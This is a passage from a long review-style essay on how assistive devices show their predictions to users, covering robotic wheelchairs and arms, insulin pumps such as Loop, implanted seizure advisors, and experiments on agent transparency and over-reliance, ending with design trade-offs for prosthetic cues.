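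The group with graphics rated the rear view 4.1 out of 5, the arrows 3.1, and the predicted path and obstacle markers only 2.4 each. The headset could show graphics only in a small area, about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, so people rarely noticed the ones on the floor. The rear view also made people turn their heads more slowly while reversing. Because it combined a camera image with the predicted path and obstacle markers, it is unclear whether people liked it for the predictions or simply for the view behind them.

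A later version, which used a headset with eye tracking, had a more encouraging result. *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2020) reports that drivers recovered faster from problems that arose when the chair did not behave as they expected. A display may slow routine driving but still help when the chair does something unexpected, so measuring total time around a course could miss its main benefit.

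A user and a robot may disagree about more than the goal or path. For example, the robot may not have recognised that a cup is already full. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to predict how the user's understanding of the objects and possible actions differs from the robot's, and to explain the difference.

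### Showing the machine's share

A designer could also display α itself. In the two-cup example, a bar reading "40%" would explain why the arm responds weakly to the joystick, but it wouldn't show which cup the software had picked. An outline around the left-hand cup would show that the software had picked the wrong one and suggest how to correct it. A drawn path would do this too, and would also show whether an odd movement is part of the plan.

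In the second part of their experiment, Collier and colleagues showed the machine's share of control as a bar and a percentage, and gave people a dial to change it. They didn't test hiding the percentage, so the results only describe how people used the dial. In two-thirds of the 192 trials, participants didn't touch the dial during the movement. The machine's average share was at or near the starting value of 50% in 54% of trials, near full autonomy in 20%, and at zero in only 5%. These figures don't show that people want an even split, because operating a dial while steering may have taken too much attention.

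People can also feel the machine's share to some extent. In the first part of the experiment, which had no display, most people could tell which of two grasps had more help when the shares differed by 20 percentage points. When they differed by 10 points, most people thought the shares were equal. Users might therefore learn little from a bar that they couldn't work out by moving the joystick, though it could help them notice small changes.

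The two arrows in the wheelchair headset give more information than a percentage would because they show direction. For the user reaching for the right-hand cup, the joystick arrow would point 30 degrees to the right and the output arrow only about 7 degrees. But the arrows don't show why they differ. Many wheelchair drivers misunderstood them, wondering for example whether they should make their own arrow match the red one. Opinions also varied more about the arrows than about any other graphic.

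### Arms that suggest the next movement

The software can also suggest a useful combination of movements for the user to control with one joystick direction, instead of blending commands. The software in Tao and colleagues' arm similarly changed what the joystick did. *In Time and Space* (2023) argues that communicating the robot's intended motion is particularly important with this kind of control, because each interaction needs precise coordination. Even a correct suggestion is hard to use if the user doesn't know which way the arm will go.

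*AdaptiX* (2023), a framework for developing and testing such controls, uses arrows to show the current and suggested directions of movement. These arrows are easier to interpret than the wheelchair's pair because they show choices, whereas the wheelchair's red arrow shows a correction the chair is already making. The framework also draws on a wider review by Pascher and colleagues of how robots communicate their intended motion, including through sound, touch, gaze and gestures.

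Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) tested this method of control with people who have limited arm movement. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, 24 participants completed 81 trials of a realistic everyday task with three input devices. Success rates were consistently high. The researchers relied mainly on what participants told them, because the participants' abilities differed too much for simple statistical comparisons. The experiment compared input devices, so it doesn't show whether people would have done worse without seeing the suggested movements.

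There is little comparable evidence from disabled users about displays of the machine's inferences. Belsare and colleagues leave testing with people who have motor impairments to future work, and the drivers in the wheelchair pilot were able-bodied. Disabled users might benefit more or less from these displays than able-bodied users do. Someone who finds every joystick movement tiring has more to gain from knowing when it is safe to let go. But tremor or spasms could make the software's model of steering less accurate, which might make its predictions wrong more often and the displayed probabilities misleading.

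Disabled users also care about things other than effort. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

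## Forecasts shown to patients by insulin systems and seizure devices

The experiments with arms and wheelchairs mostly lasted minutes or hours, but some people with diabetes or epilepsy have lived with a device's forecasts for months or years. An automated insulin system acts on its own forecast of the patient's glucose, and the patient can also act, for example by eating. A seizure advisory device only warns the patient, who then chooses how to respond. In both cases, a good response can prevent the predicted event, which makes a correct forecast look like a false alarm.

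### From a glucose reading to a dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin can cause low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion and unconsciousness. An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor worn on the body, an insulin pump, and software that adjusts the pump.

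Loop, an open-source phone app, makes a new glucose forecast every five minutes, when a new sensor reading arrives, according to LoopKit's *Algorithm Overview*. The forecast covers the next six hours, the assumed working time of an insulin dose. Loop then adjusts the basal rate, the pump's continuous background delivery, and may recommend a bolus, a larger dose given all at once. If any point on the forecast falls below a safety limit, Loop sets the basal rate to zero. Whatever the user eats or does in the meantime affects the next readings, which Loop uses to revise its forecast.

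Loop calculates this forecast without temporal-difference learning. According to LoopKit, it adds up four effects: the insulin already delivered, the food the user has entered, the recent trend in glucose, and a correction for errors in its latest forecasts. The calculation also depends on the user's settings, such as how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose, so a wrong setting or an unrecorded meal can make the forecast wrong.

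Loop shows its raw prediction as a curve. The curve assumes that insulin delivery won't change, although Loop will change it to stop a very high or low forecast from coming true. LoopKit describes the curve as a way to explain the current dose. The curve is a poor guide to the user's actual glucose in three hours. An extreme setting can push it below zero, which is impossible for glucose. A guide to Loop's displays tells users not to panic if this happens, because "this is a prediction only; not reality".

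Insulin systems differ in how much of their forecasts they show. The app for the commercial twiist pump puts a six-hour forecast on its home screen. iAPS's *User Interface* describes an open-source system that draws several forecast lines, each based on a different assumption, such as insulin delivery stopping. Pumps with Control-IQ software show a diamond that turns orange when the pump reduces basal insulin and red when it stops basal insulin because of a predicted low. If a system shows only the current reading and the dose, a user who sees the pump stop at a normal glucose level of 110 mg/dL might be unable to tell a predicted low from a fault.

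### Eating or leaving it to the algorithm

Suppose a Loop user's glucose is 110 mg/dL, and the forecast curve falls to 62 in an hour and then stays there. Anything below 70 counts as low, and Loop has already stopped the pump. The user can eat something sweet or let the algorithm handle the predicted low.

In this invented example, the pump normally delivers one unit an hour, and each unit lowers the user's glucose by 50 mg/dL. Stopping insulin for an hour would eventually leave glucose 50 mg/dL higher than the curve predicts, but the effect builds up slowly. If a tenth of it appears within the hour, glucose falls to 67 instead of 62, which is still low, so the user has good reason to eat. If the curve reached 62 only after three hours, about two-thirds of the effect would have appeared and glucose would be about 95, so the algorithm could prevent the low without the user eating. The curve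 shows the user how much time is left, whereas a red symbol would look the same in both cases.

If the user eats when the algorithm could have handled the low alone, both correct the same low and glucose can rise more than necessary. If a snack raises this user's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the snack and the hour without insulin together could leave it 90 mg/dL above the curve, at about 150.

The user also has to decide whether to record the snack. If they enter it like any other food, the software may count it when recommending a later insulin dose. Burnside, Haitana and colleagues (2023), in *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, list this among the known reasons people doubt such algorithms, and recommend explaining it in training. If the user doesn't enter the snack, glucose rises more than Loop predicted, which raises the next forecasts and may lead Loop to give more insulin.

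*Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, a study of how young people learn to manage diabetes, quotes a Control-IQ user who watches the diamond to decide whether to enter a snack. If it is orange, they wait. If it turns red and their glucose is still falling, they eat without entering the snack. If their glucose starts to rise, they enter the snack so that the pump can account for it. The display lets this person check what the pump is already doing before they add a correction.

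### Learning when to step in

Burnside and colleagues interviewed five adults and five children who had used an open-source insulin system in a New Zealand trial, along with family members. Participants studied the app's graphs closely at first. One adult described being "obsessed with looking at my phone" for a day or two before deciding that the system was doing a better job than they had. Some people overrode the system early on and later thought this had been counterproductive.

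Participants' trust grew as they watched the system's decisions, but they were also seeing better glucose levels, so the interviews can't separate the effect of seeing the algorithm's reasons from the effect of seeing it succeed. The interviewer was a member of the trial team, which may have made participants less willing to criticise the system.

People who trust an automated system may still want a say in what it does. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* reports interviews with 24 adults, adolescents and parents before they started using an automated system and again three months later. Contrary to their own expectations, most wanted to collaborate with the system once they trusted it, for example by telling it about changes in routine or how hard they were exercising. A visible forecast might help, because a user about to go running could see that the forecast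 doesn't account for the run.

*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* tested a system that doesn't require users to enter meals. Of the respondents, 82% were happy to have their glucose controlled automatically, but 27% said the algorithm didn't respond well enough, particularly when their glucose was high. Fear of hypoglycaemia was not significantly lower than with their usual care.

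### Glucose forecasts still lack a controlled test

No randomised trial seems to have compared the same insulin system with its forecast visible and hidden. Researchers could run one by removing the forecast from the screen for half the users and leaving the dosing software unchanged. Several studies of forecasts outside automated systems come close to this design, but they either changed other things at the same time or had no comparison group.

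In *Effects of a Novel Blood Glucose Forecasting Feature on Glycemic Management*, Imrisek, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied 1,411 people with type 2 diabetes who used the One Drop app. Each time they entered a reading, 1,234 of them could receive a forecast of whether their glucose would rise, fall or stay steady over the next one to eight hours. The other 177 received no forecasts. After 12 weeks, the people with forecasts had lower average glucose and recorded it more often.

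Average glucose at the start was 206 mg/dL in the forecast group and 256 in the other. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but the app withheld forecasts from people whose glucose was too variable to predict, and later from people who didn't pay. These people might have improved less anyway. Some forecasts also came with advice, such as going for a walk. The researchers worked for the company that makes the app.

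Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, studied a thresholded cue, an alert that sounds when a glucose sensor's software predicts a level of 55 mg/dL or lower within 20 minutes. They compared glucose levels in 1,424 people before and after those people got the alert. But everyone got the alert by switching to a newer generation of sensor, so it wasn't the only change.

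Recent work has focused on accuracy and ease of use. *Sugar slay* (2026) presents an app whose 30-minute forecasts had a typical error of 18 to 30 mg/dL, depending on the person. With an error of 25 mg/dL, a forecast of 80 could easily mean 55 or 105, which call for opposite responses. In *GlucoseGo*, Russon, Allen and colleagues (2026) used data from 16,430 exercise sessions to build a tool that, at the start of a session, predicts the risk of hypoglycaemia. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Glucose Prediction and Glycemic Management in Diabetes*, assesses accuracy and clinical benefit separately because an accurate forecast does not necessarily improve anyone's health.

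*Effect of a Personalized Mobile Health Intervention Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a randomised trial of an app called WARIFA. The control version leaves out the glucose forecasts and the estimated risk of low glucose at night, but it also leaves out the diary and the personalised recommendations. This trial can't isolate the effect of showing forecasts either, because any benefit could come from those other features.

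### Blue, white and red lights

The first human trial of an implanted seizure predictor began in Melbourne in 2010. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which recruited adults with drug-resistant epilepsy who had two to 12 disabling seizures a month. Surgeons implanted the device in nine men and six women aged 20 to 62. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit in the chest, which passed them to a handheld device. The handheld device showed a blue light for a low risk of a seizure, white for moderate and red for high, and also made a sound.

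The researchers recorded each patient's brain activity and seizures without giving advice, then used the recordings to build an algorithm for that patient. They turned on a patient's lights only if the red light would have preceded at least 65% of seizures and done better than a light that came on at random for the same amount of time. Eleven patients' algorithms passed, three failed, and one patient had the device removed before there were enough data.

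After the lights were turned on, the algorithm continued to meet the criteria in eight of the 11 patients. In two people, every seizure came during a red light, with an average warning of 114 minutes. The researchers enabled the blue light for five people, and it was right 98 to 100% of the time. That accuracy partly reflects how rare seizures are, since someone with six a month has none in more than 99% of hours. The blue light also had to outperform a random light, which is a better test.

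Patients had 11 device-related adverse events in the first four months. Two were serious: a chest unit that moved and a build-up of fluid around a wound. Later in the first year, two devices were removed, one because of an infection and the other because of a tight lead. Cook and colleagues found no significant change in their measures of clinical effectiveness after four months, and found that most patients had been having more seizures than they knew.

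### Confidence, distress and dependence

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the patients. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control, and one of them could now do things like play cricket. A fifth ignored it ("just kept on doing my own thing"). The sixth had never thought of herself as epileptic and became depressed. The device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel different from other people all the time. Before, she had felt strange only during a seizure.

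One of the four came to depend on the forecasts. She felt able to bake and shower safely, said the device "became me", and felt that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues think this last feeling may have been a misjudgement of her abilities, though they had no objective measure to check it against. Because the evidence comes from six people looking back on a trial, it can't show how common any of these reactions would be.

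A magazine feature, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, gives more detail about two women in the trial. Rita Leggett took medication whenever the red light came on, which was early enough for the drug to work, and she had no seizures. Hannah Galvin's light flashed constantly because the device was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She hated the device and was relieved when surgeons removed it. Leggett was one of the six people Gilbert interviewed and Galvin may have been another, so their stories are not separate evidence.

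Galvin's distress therefore came from correct warnings, not false alarms. A hundred of them a day made her aware that she was ill, but she could do little in response, since she could hardly take a drug each time. A light that is nearly always red also doesn't help anyone choose a safe time to have a bath.

The company that made the device ran out of money, and Leggett had to give hers up in 2013. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) followed one participant for six years and reported lasting trauma after the device was removed. Losing a forecast can badly affect someone who has organised their life around it.

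### Forecasts on a phone

More recent systems often don't require surgery. *User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app* (Stirling, Nurse and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people using an app that predicts seizure risk up to 60 days ahead from cycles in their past seizures and, for some, their heart rate. Of the 53 respondents who had looked at the forecast in the past month, 40% thought it accurate enough to be useful, 40% were neutral and 21% disagreed. The most common reaction to a high-risk forecast was feeling more in control. Only 12% felt anxious, afraid or uncertain, whereas 30% of non-users expected to feel that way.

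Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and people upset by the forecast may already have stopped using the app. A phone forecast is also easier to ignore than an implant. Some people felt more in control even though they were unsure the forecast was accurate, so feeling better is not good evidence that a forecast works. Users' anxiety and depression scores did not change significantly over three months.

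The accuracy of seizure forecasts is still in doubt. In a small pilot study, *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*, forecasts made in advance did better than chance for four of six people. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) found that forecasts perform much worse when they can use only past data, as they must in real life, and suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated their accuracy. Chang (2026) tested five machine-learning models on data from more than 5,000 seizure diaries, and none was significantly better than a very simple method called the Napkin forecast. *Seizure forecasting* (Karoly, Stirling and colleagues, 2026) concludes that real-world tests and approved systems for patients remain rare.

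Patients may also want a shorter warning than the one that would help them most. The 2023 review *Seizure forecasting: Where do we stand?* reports that surveyed patients preferred three to five minutes' notice because a longer wait would be stressful. That is enough time to sit down somewhere safe, but not enough for a drug taken by mouth to work.

### When acting on a forecast makes it look wrong

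Suppose a patient's red light comes on 20 times, and 12 of these warnings would be followed by a seizure if the patient did nothing. The patient takes a drug each time, and it prevents nine of the 12 seizures. Only three seizures follow the 20 warnings, so the light seems to be right 15% of the time instead of 60%. A more effective drug would make it seem even less reliable. Of the 17 warnings without a seizure, eight were false alarms and nine were correct warnings of seizures that the drug prevented, but the patient can't tell which were which.

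A patient who decides the light is useless might stop taking the drug, and the seizures would return. An algorithm that kept learning from treated patients could make the same mistake, much as the robot arm's software unlearned the walls.

Cook and colleagues avoided this problem at first by testing each algorithm before its patient could see the lights. The later results are harder to interpret. Three of the 11 algorithms stopped meeting the criteria after the lights came on, perhaps because the patients' brain signals had changed or because the patients were preventing seizures.

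Nobody seems to have measured whether patients trust a device less when its warnings help prevent the events it predicts. Leggett kept trusting her device although no seizures followed its warnings. She had been having about one seizure a week for decades, so their absence was a sign that the warnings and the drug were working. Someone who has two seizures a year could go months without one by chance, so they would have much less reason to credit the device.

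Insulin systems can deal with the problem more easily because their software can estimate the effect of a dose. If glucose stays at 95 after a forecast of 62, the system can recalculate the forecast using the insulin it actually delivered. A result close to 95 would mean that the original forecast was sound and that stopping the pump prevented the low. Showing users the recalculated forecast might keep them from dismissing the original as a mistake. Software can't yet calculate whether a particular pill prevented a particular seizure.

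A forecast could also help bring about what it predicts, for instance if a red light caused stress that triggered a seizure. The evidence for this is weak. In *Perceived seizure risk in epilepsy*, people who reported high stress were more likely to report a seizure later, but stress no longer predicted seizures once the researchers accounted for recent seizures.

Stirling and colleagues recommend trials with covert or random forecasts. Researchers record covert forecasts without showing them to patients, so they can measure accuracy without the forecasts affecting how patients behave. Showing patients random forecasts lets researchers estimate how much of the benefit comes from seeing any forecast at all.

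A small trial in Bern uses a version of the second method. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Epilepsy Cycles Longitudinal Monitoring to Inform Personalized Seizure-risk Estimation (ECLIPSE)* describes a plan for 14 people who already have a brain implant that records seizures. Each participant receives real daily forecasts in one period and uninformative ones in another, in random order and without knowing which they are getting. No results have been reported yet. The trial mainly measures how well the forecasts match the recorded seizures, so if patients prevent seizures on high-risk days, the real forecasts will look less accurate than they are.

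## How much of a prediction people need to see

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. If the precaution always works, that means acting whenever

probability of an accident > cost of the precaution ÷ cost of the accident

Suppose the software in a prosthetic hand predicts the probability that a cup will slip, and the user can put the cup down and grip it again. Dropping a full cup of coffee is 10 times as much trouble as gripping it again, so the user should grip again whenever the probability is above 10%. Dropping an empty plastic cup is only twice as much trouble, so the user should grip again only when the probability is above 50%.

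A cue fixed at 50% suits the plastic cup but not the coffee. At a probability of 40% the hand gives no signal, although carrying on with the coffee loses 4 units on average and gripping again loses only 1. If every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, someone who follows the 50% cue with coffee loses an average of 1.75 units per cup, compared with 1 for someone who always grips again. A cue at 10% would lower the average loss to 0.95. With the plastic cup, the average loss is 0.91 with the 10% cue and 0.75 with the 50% cue. If one of these levels had to be used for both cups, 10% would therefore be the better choice, but the cue would then go off for nine cups in ten and the user might soon start ignoring it.

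The raw probability would solve this problem, because the user knows what is in the cup and the software usually doesn't. But the user only needs to know whether the probability is above their own threshold. For these two cups, a weak buzz above 10% and a strong one above 50% would be enough. The user would respond to either buzz with coffee, but only to the strong one with the plastic cup. A raw display is worth the extra attention if the stakes vary widely, only the user knows them, and the user has time to read it.

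The thresholds also depend on how well the precaution works. If gripping again prevents only half of drops, the threshold for coffee doubles to 20%, and regripping the plastic cup is never worth the effort. The calculation needs a probability, but a discounted prediction combines how likely an event is with how soon it will come.

### Experiments that varied the amount shown

Most experiments on how much a machine should show have used simulated military tasks on a screen. Many follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It sorts what a machine can show into three levels. Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do, level 2 is why, and level 3 is what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. On a prosthetic arm, level 1 might be "hand next", level 2 "you usually close the hand after this reach", and level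 3 an 80% chance that the user will accept the switch. A designer can show level 3 without level 2.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, outside information, such as what the commander wanted, made the recommended plan the wrong choice. The following figures are calculated from those in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of five such studies.

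| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

People made the right choice in about 68% of missions when they saw only the plan, 80% when they also saw the reasons for it, and 86% when they saw a note on uncertainty as well. Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 63%. The reasons accounted for most of the improvement in accepting good plans, while the note on uncertainty, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in some unknown way, mainly helped people reject bad ones. People had their own intelligence messages to check the plan against, so a note like this could show them where their knowledge mattered.

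The extra information did not increase workload or response time. People also trusted the software's suggestions more with the full display than with only the plan. But when Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen, people took significantly longer to respond as the display showed more, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). They again performed best with the full display.

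Showing uncertainty was less useful in a study of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants used four displays in varying order. Adding the robot's predictions to a display of its reasons helped them understand those reasons and tell what it would do next. Adding its uncertainty as well did not improve their understanding further or raise their trust. Workload was the same with all four displays. These participants monitored the robot but had no recommendation to accept or reject, which may be why knowing its uncertainty didn't help them.

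Later reviews broadly agree that disclosure helps. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that disclosure typically helps people accept and reject advice more accurately, and that most studies find it doesn't slow their decisions. Some studies found no benefit, or found that people became too ready to agree with the advice. The evidence is fairly limited. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which searched for controlled experiments in safety-critical fields, included 17.

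### When more information does harm

In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, software called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report it came from. According to Bhaskara, the group that saw the reason without the report's age accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the others. Adding the report's age cancelled the benefit of the reason. People may not have known how to interpret an hour-old report of fog, just as a prosthesis user may not know how to interpret a raw prediction of 0.53.

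The group that performed best reported significantly less trust than the group shown the most detail. A designer who chose between these displays by trust score would have picked one that people performed worse with.

Seeing predictions can also lead people to make worse choices. In another of Wright's experiments, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw a forecast of how each route would affect the mission's total resources used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons behind the suggested routes. Battery use did not differ, so the evidence of harm is limited to one of the two resources.

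Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information*, studied trust in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. The 103 students saw either their final grade alone, the grade with an explanation of how the algorithm corrected for harsh or careless graders, or both of these plus the original grades from their peers. They then rated how fair and accurate the system was and how much they trusted and understood it. The table gives the average rating on a scale from 0 to 6.

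| What students saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Students with disappointing grades trusted the system most when they saw only the explanation. Kizilcec suggests that the original grades either confused them or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. The groups were small, and less trust isn't necessarily bad, since a student who sees that four classmates gave very different grades has learned something true about the system. The more useful finding for a prosthesis is that the amount of information made no significant difference to trust among students who got about the grade they expected, so a user may want a reason only when the arm does something surprising.

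In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same prediction, but only some saw the model's formula. The simplest formula, which used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, made it much easier to guess what the model would predict. But people who saw it did not follow the model's good predictions more closely.

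The formula also made people worse at noticing a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they told some participants that the combination of rooms was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

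In a learning prosthesis, the formula would correspond to the weights behind a prediction. The first two experiments also tested the effect of showing the prediction itself, because they included a group that had no model. People who saw a prediction made better estimates than this group for ordinary apartments, but worse ones for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced.

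### Over-reliance and displays of confidence

Following a machine when it is wrong is called over-reliance. A common remedy is to show how confident the machine is, so that people know when to doubt it. The evidence for this remedy is fairly weak. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so this result could hide benefits in particular tasks.

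Who was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments, the AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. By that reasoning, a prosthesis user should be good at catching a wrong choice of joint, because they know best what they want to do. They may be worse at judging a predicted slip, because they can't feel the cup.

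*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested the effect of showing people a system's confidence in its advice during a task about managing unmanned vehicles. More information about the basis for the advice made people faster and more accurate, lowered their workload and raised their trust. Telling them whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make them more accurate.

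The threshold calculation suggests one possible reason. When there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to take the option that is more than 50% likely to be right. The person should therefore accept a recommendation whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. Confidence should change the decision only if one mistake is worse than the other or the person has information the machine lacks. Mercado's participants had such information, which may be why seeing the uncertainty helped them reject bad plans.

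Later research has separated advice from the information behind it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied both in a similar task. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to be most useful without one. People did decide faster and report less workload and more trust when they had the most information. If the same holds for an arm, a rising vibration might be more useful when the user also knows which joint it refers to. The vibration that Edwards and colleagues used to announce a switch didn't indicate the joint.

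The most recent evidence on explanations is more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.35. The gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't establish that the explanations caused these larger gains, and they report no separate effect for confidence displays.

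Even if explanations did cause the gains, they may not have reduced over-reliance. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept the AI's mistakes, as Mercado and Wright did.

### From a screen to a moving limb

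People who choose a plan on a screen can usually finish reading before they act, but someone steering a robot arm toward a wall may have half a second's warning. So the finding that extra information doesn't slow people down is unlikely to apply to a moving limb if the information comes as text or numbers. Chen and colleagues suggested that under time pressure people may need only the machine's intended action and the expected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The suggestion fits the robot-arm experiment by Brooks and Szafir, where showing the goal and path made people more willing to let go of the controls, but that experiment didn't test the effect of also showing reasons.

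The threshold calculation applies at any speed, but nobody can work it out while reaching for a cup, so the user has to judge the stakes and decide how cautious to be beforehand. Someone picking up hot coffee can decide in advance to respond to the weak buzz, and then only needs to recognise it during the movement.

The problem with unusual cases probably applies to limbs too, though for a different reason. People pricing apartments had time to notice the extra bathrooms but didn't look. Edwards's participants sometimes moved the wrong joint after an automatic switch because they were already moving when it happened. With a limb, over-reliance can come from speed as well as misplaced trust, so a warning about an unusual case has to arrive before the movement starts. Over-reliance can also do more lasting harm with a limb, because a learning arm may treat a mistake as correct once the user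 accepts it.

Findings on overload are harder to transfer. A column of coefficients takes visual attention away from a floor plan, whereas a vibration leaves the eyes free. With months of practice, a user might respond to a rising vibration without thinking, much as drivers respond to the sound of an engine. They might also learn to ignore it, and hour-long experiments can't show which would happen. Findings on workload may not transfer either. Some participants at a screen had other tasks, such as answering messages and watching for threats, but they didn't have to control a limb at the same time.

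### Five ways to limit what a device shows

A designer can show a prediction all the time, only above a threshold, on request, only when the software is uncertain, or less and less as the user learns. No experiment seems to have compared all five on the same device, so the table is based on how each one works.

| Design | Can the user weigh the stakes? | Attention needed | Errors it can leave hidden |
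|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | yes | constant | those the user overlooks |
| Threshold only | only if the threshold fits | brief | risks below the threshold |
| On request | yes, if there is time to ask | only when asking | those the user doesn't suspect |
| When uncertain | in doubtful cases | occasional | confident mistakes |
| Faded | mostly at first | less with practice | new ones that appear later |

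Showing predictions all the time suits slow tasks with varying stakes. In the experiment by Belsare and colleagues, where a robot arm's guesses about the user's goal were always shown, hardly anyone preferred them hidden. But a constant signal can become tiresome. When a controller's output was played as continuous tones, some people found the sound distracting.

Threshold-only cues need the least interpretation, so they are the natural choice for fast movements. Their weakness is that the threshold is fixed. The designer could add a second threshold, as with the two buzzes, or give the user a switch that lowers the threshold from 50% to 10% for careful tasks. A camera that recognised a full cup could do the same automatically, but the user would then also have to watch for its mistakes. A learned rule for when to signal could also adjust the threshold, though this would make the cue's meaning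 less stable.

Showing information only on request keeps the display simple, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest it as a way to avoid overload. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* has since studied the idea with people who could choose how much information to see while assigning vehicles to missions. A prosthesis user can't stop to ask in the middle of a grasp, and has no reason to ask about a mistake they haven't noticed. Requests make more sense afterwards. A user whose arm has just switched to the wrong joint could press a button and hear that the arm had learned to predict a switch at that position. Kizilcec's results suggest that an explanation helps trust most at such moments, and that it should be brief.

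Showing only uncertain predictions would reduce the number of signals. Suppose an arm makes 100 automatic switches. For 80 of them, it calculates a 95% chance that the user will accept the new joint, and for the other 20, a 60% chance. If these probabilities are accurate, it will make four mistakes in the first group and eight in the second. Announcing only the 20 less certain switches would give the user a chance to catch eight of the 12 mistakes, with a fifth as many signals as announcing every switch. The other four mistakes would come without warning, when the user had learned to take silence as a sign of safety.

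Real software can also make confident predictions for bad reasons. The arm in Edwards's ball task had no camera, so it could strongly predict a switch at a spot where there was no longer a ball. A display based on the arm's own uncertainty would not reveal this kind of mistake. For the message about odd apartments, the researchers instead picked out the unusual cases themselves. They propose training a second model to detect such cases. On an arm, that model might recognise a posture or sequence of movements that the arm has rarely encountered.

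A faded display starts with frequent signals and withdraws them as the user learns to anticipate the device. Two findings give this approach some indirect support. The participant who felt a vibration before automatic switches needed it less over time, and Stuttaford found that people retained more skill after training with delayed feedback than with live feedback. Fading also reduces the risk that people will start ignoring a constant signal before it matters.

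It is hard to know when to fade the signals. A user who moves before the signal may have learned to predict the arm, or may have stopped checking it. The arm could test for this by occasionally leaving out an automatic switch when the user is doing something safe. A user who understood the arm would notice the missing switch and make it manually, while one who had stopped checking would move the wrong joint. The signals would also have to return when the arm's behaviour changes, for instance after a software update or several reversed switches in a row. If the arm keeps learning, the user may need them again long after mastering its original behaviour.
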